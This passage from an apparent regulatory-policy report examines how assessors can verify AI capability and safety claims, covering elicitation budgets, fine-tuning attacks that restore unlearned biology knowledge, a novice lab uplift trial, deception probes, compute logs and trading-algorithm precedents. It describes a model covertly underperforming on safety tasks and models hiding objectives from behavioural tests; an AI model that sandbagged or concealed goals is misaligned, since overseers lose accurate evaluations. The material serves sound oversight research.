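In the formula, *p* is the success rate with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. If the testers used a poor prompt, a thousand failures give a precise estimate of the success rate with that prompt, but not with a better one. *Under-elicitation* means testing a system in a way that doesn't show all it can do. Missing tools can cause it, as with the model that exploited 5 per cent of software flaws until another team gave it better tools and working methods. A small budget can also cause it, because many models do better on hard problems when they have more time to reason.

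*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about chemical and biological (CB) risk, questions the budget in one of Anthropic's biology tests, which involved designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A million tokens cost about $50, while the reviewers put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

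The reviewers ask Anthropic to publish how the score changes as the budget grows, though they do not show that a larger budget would have raised it. Regulators could usefully make the same request. If a model scores 10, 18 and 25 per cent as its budget doubles and doubles again, the test stopped too early. If it scores 25, 26 and 26 per cent, a larger budget will probably not help, though a different method might.

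### Restoring knowledge that a model seemed to have lost

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference the testing method can make. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as Claude.) The researchers applied eight *unlearning* methods to a small version of Llama 3, whose weights Meta had published. Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular kind of knowledge, in this case knowledge of biology that could help someone do harm, while leaving the rest intact.

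They then tried to get the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five searched for input text that would make the model answer correctly, and the other six altered the model itself, for example by training it a little further. The researchers measured the results with a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent. The table gives the results for the original model and four of the unlearning methods.

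| Model | Score before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best alteration of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearned with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The model treated with RR would have misled a tester with only black-box access. Its score was close to guessing, and the best input attack raised it by just two points. But altering the model restored most of the ability it seemed to have lost. Che and colleagues report that very brief further training undid even the best unlearning methods. TAR held up better, but it damaged the model, which did very badly on a test of longer answers and often struggled to write fluently.

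An assessor with white-box access can run a much more demanding test by training the model further. This test is essential for a model with published weights, because any user can do the same. It can also be useful for a closed model, because nobody can try every possible input. There are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. In experiments by Che and colleagues, further training usually recovered more ability than input attacks did, and models that resisted one also tended to resist the other. They suggest using further training as a harsh test, much as engineers design a building to bear several times its expected load.

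The best result from altering a model is not a guaranteed ceiling on what input attacks can achieve, because on the original model the best input attack did slightly better than the best alteration. The experiment also covered only one model, with eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and only knowledge that the researchers knew it had once had. When a developer says that its model never learned something, an assessor who trains the model further may teach it that knowledge rather than uncover it. The distinction matters less if the concern is theft of the weights, because a thief could do the same training.

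### "Can once" and "can reliably"

If a system succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Its chance of succeeding in all ten is about six in a million. A developer could report either figure for the same system.

A high score on a single try can also make a model look more dependable than it is. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of a set of easy questions correctly when asked each one once. If its mistakes are random, it has only a 77 per cent chance of answering a given question correctly five times in a row. If it instead always fails on the same 5 per cent of questions, it answers the rest correctly every time.

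A regulator who saw only the single-try score could not tell these two models apart. To find out how dependable a model is, the regulator should ask for results across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

The zero-success formula also applies to claims of reliability, with errors counted instead of successes. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To support a claim of 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs 59 successes in a row, and for 99.9 per cent reliability it needs 2,995. Long tasks are especially demanding, because a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37 per cent of the time.

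For a claim about danger, a single success usually matters more than the failures, since an attacker can discard those. This holds only if attempts take little time or money and the attacker can recognise a successful one. A person looking for a software flaw can run each program the model writes and see at once whether it works. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may need weeks to find out that a step was wrong, and may never learn which one. In that setting, an unreliable model is less dangerous than its best answer suggests.

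### A null result: 153 novices in a laboratory

The most direct public evidence on this question comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the participants, 77 had access to AI models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

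Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The difference was not significant, but a regulator also needs to know how large a difference the trial could have missed.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the internet group's or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. If the true rate without AI were 6.6 per cent, the top of the interval would correspond to a rate with AI of about 17 per cent.

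The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

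To use more of the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86 per cent probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

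Before reading such numbers, the regulator should decide what size of effect would matter. The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models used by people like these if the regulator would act only on a tenfold increase, but it does not settle the question if a doubling would be enough.

The trial also does not show how much a more skilled user would have gained from the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

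Anthropic later said that its models could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. That statement is consistent with the trial, because the models were newer and the trial's results did not rule out a modest benefit, or even a doubling.

### The inability argument

When a developer concludes from tests that a system cannot do something dangerous, its argument usually needs four premises:

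1. *Coverage*: a system that could do the dangerous thing would have succeeded at some of the test tasks.
2. *Elicitation*: the testers got at least as much out of the system as a realistic attacker would.
3. *Effort*: the system did its best.
4. *Margin*: the system fell far enough short that foreseeable improvements will not close the gap before the next test.

The argument can be weak even if each premise is likely to be true. If a regulator gives each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is 66 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent is the chance that the tests do not show what the developer says they show, which is different from the chance that the system is dangerous.

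Anthropic used an argument of this kind in November 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns a model's ability to replace the rare experts who could develop new weapons of these types. The decision drew on an exercise in which people used the model to produce research plans. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and agrees with the decision.

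Participants worked on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Neither is a weapon, so the argument holds only if a model able to replace weapons experts would also do well at these tasks. That is plausible, because the weaknesses Anthropic reports are general. The model overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered, and either mistake would be serious for an expert on new weapons. No plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

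The evidence still comes from a small number of people, with 16 participants in each scenario. Thirteen in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Such opinions are a weak measure of how much the model helped. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. A comparison group working without the model would provide better evidence.

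Outsiders had raised a similar concern about the previous version, Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong review agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but noted that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check the conclusion.

Anthropic's own results give the most reason to doubt the premise about elicitation. Teams reported serious practical problems, some of which Anthropic attributes to its products and tools, not necessarily to the model. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect software that a determined user could replace. The exercise also had a 16-hour limit, whereas CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that could spend months on a project and build tools for it. A longer exercise, with the practical problems fixed, would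 test the claim more fairly.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks than it was capable of, without disclosing this. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2. A model that was quietly holding back might produce such failures, but a real weakness is the simpler explanation, since earlier models made similar mistakes. More testing of the same kind could not show which explanation is right because, as Seth and Sankarapu argue, a model that hides an ability produces the same test results as one that lacks it. Evidence from the model's internals could help.

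Anthropic has found it harder to judge whether its models fall short of the CB-2 threshold. In June it said its decision that Mythos 5 fell short was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In November it was again somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1. The contents list of its August risk report includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so a reviewer comparing the June and November decisions should first check whether both used the same definition of the threshold.

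Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The highest feasibility score, however, did not rise above 3. The margin below the threshold looks comfortable if only feasibility counts, but it is shrinking if time saved also counts. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close the model came to it.

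Progress in other areas suggests that a margin can narrow quickly. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research in September and found it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results are easy to check. METR based this mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, and a model that gets better at AI research may not get better at biology. But developers often improve many abilities at once, and Anthropic's August risk report says one limitation of its misalignment assessment is that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". Mowshowitz thinks this modest upgrade is unlikely to have crossed the line, but is not convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

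One remedy is to add warning levels between capability thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic took precautions for Mythos 5 against both known and new weapons, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. The post proposes keeping both thresholds and basing the levels between them on how far a model removes particular obstacles. For example, a developer could commit to a longer exercise and an outside review as soon as any plan scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility.

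A regulator can also set conditions under which its judgement expires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. For Mythos 5.2, the finding might be that teams with a stated level of expertise, using named tools for 16 hours, produced no plan that graders rated above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It would lapse if Anthropic trained the model further, gave users substantially better tools for biology, or learned that someone had obtained a better result.

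## Inspecting source code, model weights and training records

When tests cannot settle a claim, a regulator can ask to look inside the system. For a trading algorithm, this means reading the source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. The US futures regulator abandoned a plan to give its staff easier access to such code after working on it for more than four years.

### Regulation AT

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises US markets in futures, contracts to trade something such as wheat or a currency at a set price on a later date. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), or Regulation AT, proposed new safeguards for firms that trade by algorithm. Each firm would have to keep all the code it used in live trading and a record of who made each material change, when and why. Skadden's *CFTC Proposes Regulation AT for Automated Trading* (2016), a law firm's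 summary, explains that the CFTC and the Department of Justice could inspect the code on request, without a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence, which the recipient can challenge).

Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable trade secrets and that hackers might steal it from government computers. Some argued that inspection without a subpoena would be unconstitutional. Others had bought their software from vendors that did not let customers see the code, so they could not show it to an inspector.

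The CFTC replied that it had never meant to store the code centrally, and it narrowed the plan. Under its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), staff could no longer request code on their own authority. The commissioners would have to approve each request, either as a subpoena or as a "special call", which surveillance staff already used to get information from traders. The revision also applied only to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day, about 120 by the CFTC's estimate.

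Supporters argued that regulators needed the code to understand what had happened after a market disruption. Better Markets, a campaign group, wrote that without it, regulators would face "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, said that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines". He pointed out that the agency had long reviewed the confidential records of human traders, and had protected source code it had obtained in the past.

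Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, noted that the CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which lets the owner contest the scope, timing and manner of the request. A special call would remove that right and would be no faster, because it needed the same vote as a subpoena. Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep the code safe, after hackers had taken 21.5 million records from its personnel office.

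The CFTC never had a good answer on speed. It defended the special call by arguing that subpoenas are for investigating suspected offences, whereas surveillance staff might need code after an unexplained disruption. The fear of theft is less persuasive if inspectors read the code at the firm's premises and take nothing away. Giancarlo had wanted this written into the rule, but the CFTC only listed it as an option.

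In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw all of Regulation AT, as FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reported. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority also ruled out any future proposal to make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Neither dissenter defended access without a subpoena. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought its work on risk controls still had value, and Rostin Behnam argued that the industry's dislike of a few provisions was no reason to discard the rest.

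CFTC staff can therefore still read a firm's code when the commissioners approve a subpoena, but they cannot routinely check whether firms describe their algorithms accurately.

### What the code would have shown

Reading code is most useful for finding branches that rarely run, such as Citadel Securities' FastFill. The program always contained the instruction for what to do when a direct feed showed a better price than the public feed, whether or not any order triggered it.

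But a program's behaviour also depends on its settings and on the data it receives. Suppose an algorithm contains the rule "reject any order worth more than the limit" and looks up the limit in a separate file. The safeguard works if the limit is set to $1 million but blocks almost nothing if it is set to $10 billion, and an inspector who read only the code could not tell which limit was in use.

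Trading firms made a similar point at a CFTC meeting in June 2016. KCG, a large trading firm, said that to explain a strange trade it would look first at its log files, which record what the system received and did. The cause could be a fault in the code, but it could also be bad data, a changed setting or a person's intervention. The CFTC accepted this, and in the 2016 revision it added settings to its definition of source code and required firms to keep their logs for five years. However, it did not require firms to create logs, so regulators might have had none to inspect.

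An inspector therefore needs the code, the settings and the logs from the same day. Even with these, an inspector would not have learned that Pipeline owned its main trader, or that staff had failed to keep a promise.

### Limits that do not depend on the algorithm

Supervisors mostly rely on something simpler, which is to restrict the orders an algorithm can send. ESMA expects trading firms in the EU to have five kinds of limit for each instrument they trade by algorithm:

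- a price collar, which blocks orders priced too far from the market
- a maximum value for an order
- a maximum volume for an order
- a cap on the number of messages sent to the exchange
- a throttle, which stops a strategy that has repeated itself too many times.

A *hard block* stops an order that breaches one of these limits, while a *soft block* only warns the trader, who may still go ahead. EU rules require hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well. Firms can easily describe one as the other, so ESMA tells supervisors that a block is not hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also must not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones, so firms should check the original order as well as the pieces. They should also involve risk and compliance staff in any change to the limits.

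An inspector can test a limit on a trading algorithm's orders without knowing how the algorithm decides what to buy. If a firm says that no order can exceed €1 million, the inspector asks it to send one for €1,000,001 in a test system. The inspector then tries a €2 million order in ten pieces, logs in as a trader and attempts to raise the limit, and asks for the list of people who can change it. These checks take an afternoon, and the results remain valid when the firm rewrites its trading strategy, as long as the mechanism that blocks oversized orders stays the same.

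The location of the block affects how much an inspector has to check. At many firms in the FCA's review, all orders passed through an internal server that checked them, so an inspector could test that server alone. ESMA would like firms to write hard limits into the algorithm where possible. Those limits are harder for a trader to change, but an inspector has to check every algorithm and repeat the check after each update.

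Hard limits prevent certain accidents, but they do not show that a firm treats its customers the way it says it does. A price collar would not have exposed FastFill, because all of its trades were at the best public price or better.

### Permissions and knowledge

Developers of AI agents can use the same kind of limit for what an agent has permission to do. The table gives some examples.

| Claim about an AI agent | Can a limit outside the model enforce it? | How an inspector could test it |
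|---|---|---|
| It cannot spend more than £500 a day | Yes, in the payment system | Try to pay £501, then make six payments of £100 |
| It cannot reach the internet | Yes, in the network | Try to open a public website from the agent's machine |
| It cannot delete customer records | Yes, in the database | Log in with the agent's account and try to delete one |
| It does not know how to grow a virus | No | No single test; the assessor has to try to draw the knowledge out |

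In the first three cases, the agent's intelligence matters less because another system makes the final decision. An inspector still has to look for other routes, such as a second payment account. Simple checks are worth doing even when everyone believes the limit is in place. Anthropic's testers told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. They would probably have found the mistake if they had tried to open a public website from inside the test environment.

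Knowledge is different because a model can pass it on in ordinary text. A payment system can enforce a £500 limit by comparing numbers, but no such number separates a harmless paragraph about viruses from a dangerous one. A developer can use a filter to try to classify text by its meaning, then make a safeguard claim about the filter, but an assessor has to examine the model itself to support a limit claim about its knowledge.

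### Why model weights do not read like code

An AI model also has source code, which is the program that trains and runs it. An inspector could see from the code how the model's numbers combine to produce an answer, but not what the model has learned, which is stored in the weights.

A small model has about eight billion weights. Reading one every second would take more than 250 years and reveal almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning on its own. No weight corresponds to an instruction such as "refuse questions about nerve agents". Training spreads such behaviour over many weights, which also contribute to unrelated behaviour. In one form of this, called *superposition*, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (the small units that make up the network), so one neuron may respond to several concepts.

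Inspectors therefore have to experiment on the weights. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings.

### What white-box access adds

An assessor with white-box access can try to restore knowledge that seems lost by training a copy of the model further, as Che and colleagues did. But this may teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it knew. To tell which happened, the assessor can give the same training to a similar model that never saw the material. If the first model's score rises from 25 to 65 per cent after 100 examples and the second model's reaches only 30, the first probably had the knowledge already. The developer may need to supply the second model, since few outsiders could afford to build one.

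Assessors can also use a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. To build a probe for deception, an assessor collects examples of honest and deceptive answers, records the numbers for each, and finds the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. The assessor then tests the probe on new examples.

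Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments on realistic concealment scenarios in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999. These probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

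Those are good results, but wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest answers can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 per cent of them would flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. The flags would help an investigator decide which answers to read first, but a flag would not be enough to accuse a developer. The probe may also miss kinds of deception that were not among the examples used to build it.

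Probes can detect things that a model's answers do not reveal. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, a probe showed that a reasoning model's internal tendency to refuse a request fell sharply partway through its reasoning.

An assessor can also compare versions of a model before and after a stage of training. Developers usually train a model to predict text first, then train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a developer claims that the later training removed the model's knowledge of a toxin, and the share of questions it answers correctly on the subject fell from 70 per cent to 25 per cent. If a probe can still pick out the right answer from the finished version's internal activity 68 per cent of the time, the training probably changed the model's answers without removing the knowledge. The developer could then make a safeguard claim, but not a limit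 claim.

### Seth and Sankarapu's argument

In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu argued that governments were relying on behavioural tests to support claims that such tests cannot verify, especially the claim that a model has no hidden properties, such as a secret objective. A model that hides a secret objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model without one.

How serious this is in practice depends on how reliably a model can hide its objective. Suppose a regulator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden objective would pass half the time, a pass lowers the odds to 1 to 18. If it would pass 99 per cent of the time, a pass lowers them only to about 1 to 9.1. The test results do not show which figure is right, because a model that successfully hides its objective leaves no sign of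 it. For the same reason, the upper bound that testers calculate from a run of failures does not help.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that even if safety cases work without certainty in aviation and medicine, they may not work for the most capable AI models. Engineers in those fields understand most of the ways a product can fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which it operates, but neither is true of these models.

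The researchers also compared the claims that 21 laws and other frameworks call for with the access that independent checkers usually get. They ranked access on five levels, from observing behaviour, up through white-box access, to access for state inspectors. In each of the seven main cases, checkers lacked the access needed to verify at least one claim. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme came closest to providing enough access, because many of its tests concern narrow properties that an outsider can check. California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most capable models, did worst. These results call for some caution because they rely on the researchers' judgement, and only four of the 21 laws and frameworks were checked against the original legal text.

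Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for establishing narrow bounds on a capability when the stakes are moderate. They also concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to establish what those tests cannot. The sparse autoencoder, one ambitious interpretability technique, is meant to separate a model's activity into understandable parts, but several teams have found it less useful than simple probes.

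Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making a biological weapon. An independent assessor would then try to reproduce three results:

1. A probe recognises requests of this kind, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. Switching off the parts of the model that the developer says cause refusals makes refusals fall substantially, by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
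3. The mechanism is stronger after safety training than before it.

The assessor would have a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and would publish the outcome whether or not the results held up.

This would be much better evidence for a safeguard claim than a list of refused requests. But it would not show that the model has no hidden objective, because a model could have a real mechanism for refusing weapons requests and a secret aim as well. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that an assessor could reproduce a probe's results even though the probe does not track the mechanism that matters. They require three kinds of evidence partly to reduce this risk. If the pilot fails, they think governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

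### Training records and computing logs

Inspectors can learn things from training records that are hard to find in a model's weights. These records include the data, the code and settings, intermediate versions of the model and the amount of computing used. If a developer says it left virology papers out of the training data, an inspector can search the data for them. This is more direct than questioning the model, though a search for exact titles or phrases would miss a summary of the same work on another website.

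Seth and Sankarapu mention a blind exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had put into a model. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the exercise does not show how much of the advantage came from the tools.

The amount of computing also matters legally. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. Outsiders often estimate the main part of training with a rule of thumb:

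operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The parameters are roughly the weights. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If an outsider guessed 900 billion parameters, the estimate would be 1.08 × 10^26, which would wrongly put the model above California's threshold. An inspector with the developer's logs does not need to guess, and can check the total against the chips' running time. If 10,000 chips ran for 104 days at an average of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they performed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure calculated from parameters and tokens.

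Outside estimates of training compute may be unreliable. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people often overestimate the computing needed to train its models, according to the Chinese technology article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many "used considerably less" and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

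This is a problem for plans to control AI by watching only the largest computing centres, because a capable model may not need one, as backslashN points out. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN suggests that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. The statement also comes from the developer, which can have fewer legal duties if the figure is low. A regulator should ask for each model's total and the logs behind it.

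The regulator also has to specify which computing counts towards the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the computing. Developers now also use a lot of computing to generate artificial training data and to train models to reason, and current rules often leave some of this out. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to have an older model write its training data. The total exceeds 10^26 only if the second figure counts.

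Logs can also show how a company divides its computing between research, customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record the purpose, user and chip-hours of every job on their machines. An auditor could first check whether the log accounts for all the available chip time. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if its log accounts for 65 million, including idle time, almost 10 per cent is missing. It would be harder to catch a company that recorded work on a new model as safety research. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

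Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its use of computing. It also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators based at the company will monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Another possible measure is *pretraining loss*, which indicates how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's losses since its early models. OpenAI's chief scientist had already published similar figures and suggested that companies use loss to set common limits. A regulator with access to the model from that stage could measure its loss independently, on text the regulator chooses. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that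 teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more capable without any change in this measure.

### The AI Office's power to look inside

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can do so when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The Office can request access to the model through the provider's API or by other technical means, including source code. As with requests for documents, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine.

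Giancarlo warned in 2016 that if the CFTC could demand trading code, other regulators would want the code of driverless cars and search engines. The CFTC dropped its plan, but a decade later the EU has a comparable power over AI models. The EU can use it when a developer's documents are inadequate, even if it does not suspect an offence.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. Its reference to other technical means probably covers weights, and without access to them the AI Office could not use probes or train a model further. Settling this before an urgent case would be sensible, since a provider might agree to show its code but dispute access to its weights.

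The AI Office may also have too few staff to use this power. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and says there are even fewer qualified outside experts. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Inspecting without taking a copy

Developers are right to worry about copies of their weights and training records, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and a rival could use its training methods. The CFTC's 2016 revision already contained the simplest precautions, which let inspectors visit the firm or read the code on a computer with no network connection.

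Seth and Sankarapu propose running experiments on weights inside a *secure enclave*, hardware that keeps data sealed off even while a program is using it. The developer loads the model, the assessor sends in a test, and only the results come out. They think this would work now for probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with more than 405 billion, enclaves are still too slow for the full set of experiments. Comparing a model before and after training also requires the developer to load the earlier version, which it may consider even more sensitive.

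Assessors need protection too, since they have to keep their test tasks secret from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people who design inspections have paid too little attention to the evaluator's privacy. An enclave can keep each side's material hidden from the other if the developer does not control it alone.

Limiting how much data can leave the enclave protects the weights well. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. If an assessor could take out only one megabyte of results a day, copying the whole model would take more than 380 years.

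The same limit does little to protect source code and training records, because a valuable training method may fit in a paragraph that an inspector could memorise. A regulator has to rely on rules for inspectors instead, such as limiting access to a short list of named people, requiring them to work in a secure reading room and banning them from working for a competitor for some time afterwards. CFTC staff already face criminal penalties if they disclose trade secrets.

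## Confirming that the deployed system is the one that was checked

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers was running old software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

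### The eighth server

The servers ran a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code to the router so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

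Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. From then on, if Power Peg had been switched on, it would have kept sending orders after trading the number of shares the customer wanted.

Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July. One of them missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake.

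The new code worked, so reviewing it would not have found the fault. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found it. The check would have had to cover every server, because an inspector who picked four of the eight at random would have missed the faulty one half the time.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven good servers while they looked for the cause. Orders carrying the flag began to trigger Power Peg there too. All eight servers now had the old code, which had caused no trouble in July but was dangerous in August because the incoming orders had changed. A firm therefore needs to compare each server with the approved version, not just with the other servers, and it needs to have approved that version for the inputs it will receive.

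The SEC (2013) reported that Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the Market Access Rule. It also found that the yearly certificate from Knight's chief executive was defective.

### Which changes call for a new check

Trading firms must retest an algorithm after every material change. ESMA counts a change as material if it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules, so a firm cannot skip the test by arguing that the change will probably make no difference. The firm must also approve each material change and record the change and when it was made.

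ESMA gives a non-exhaustive list of six kinds of change after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent changes for an AI product.

| Kind of change | ESMA's examples for trading | Equivalent in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | A new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request |
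| Execution behaviour | Order types, how it splits or routes orders | A larger computing budget per task, or more attempts |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or types of asset | New groups of users, languages or kinds of work |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, alerts, the logic of the off switch | Looser or stricter safety filters |
| External dependencies | New vendors, data feeds or means of access | New tools, such as web search or the ability to run code |
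| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning parts | New weights |

Only the last kind of change requires new weights. An AI developer that promised to tell the regulator about every new model could keep that promise and still make the other five kinds without reporting them.

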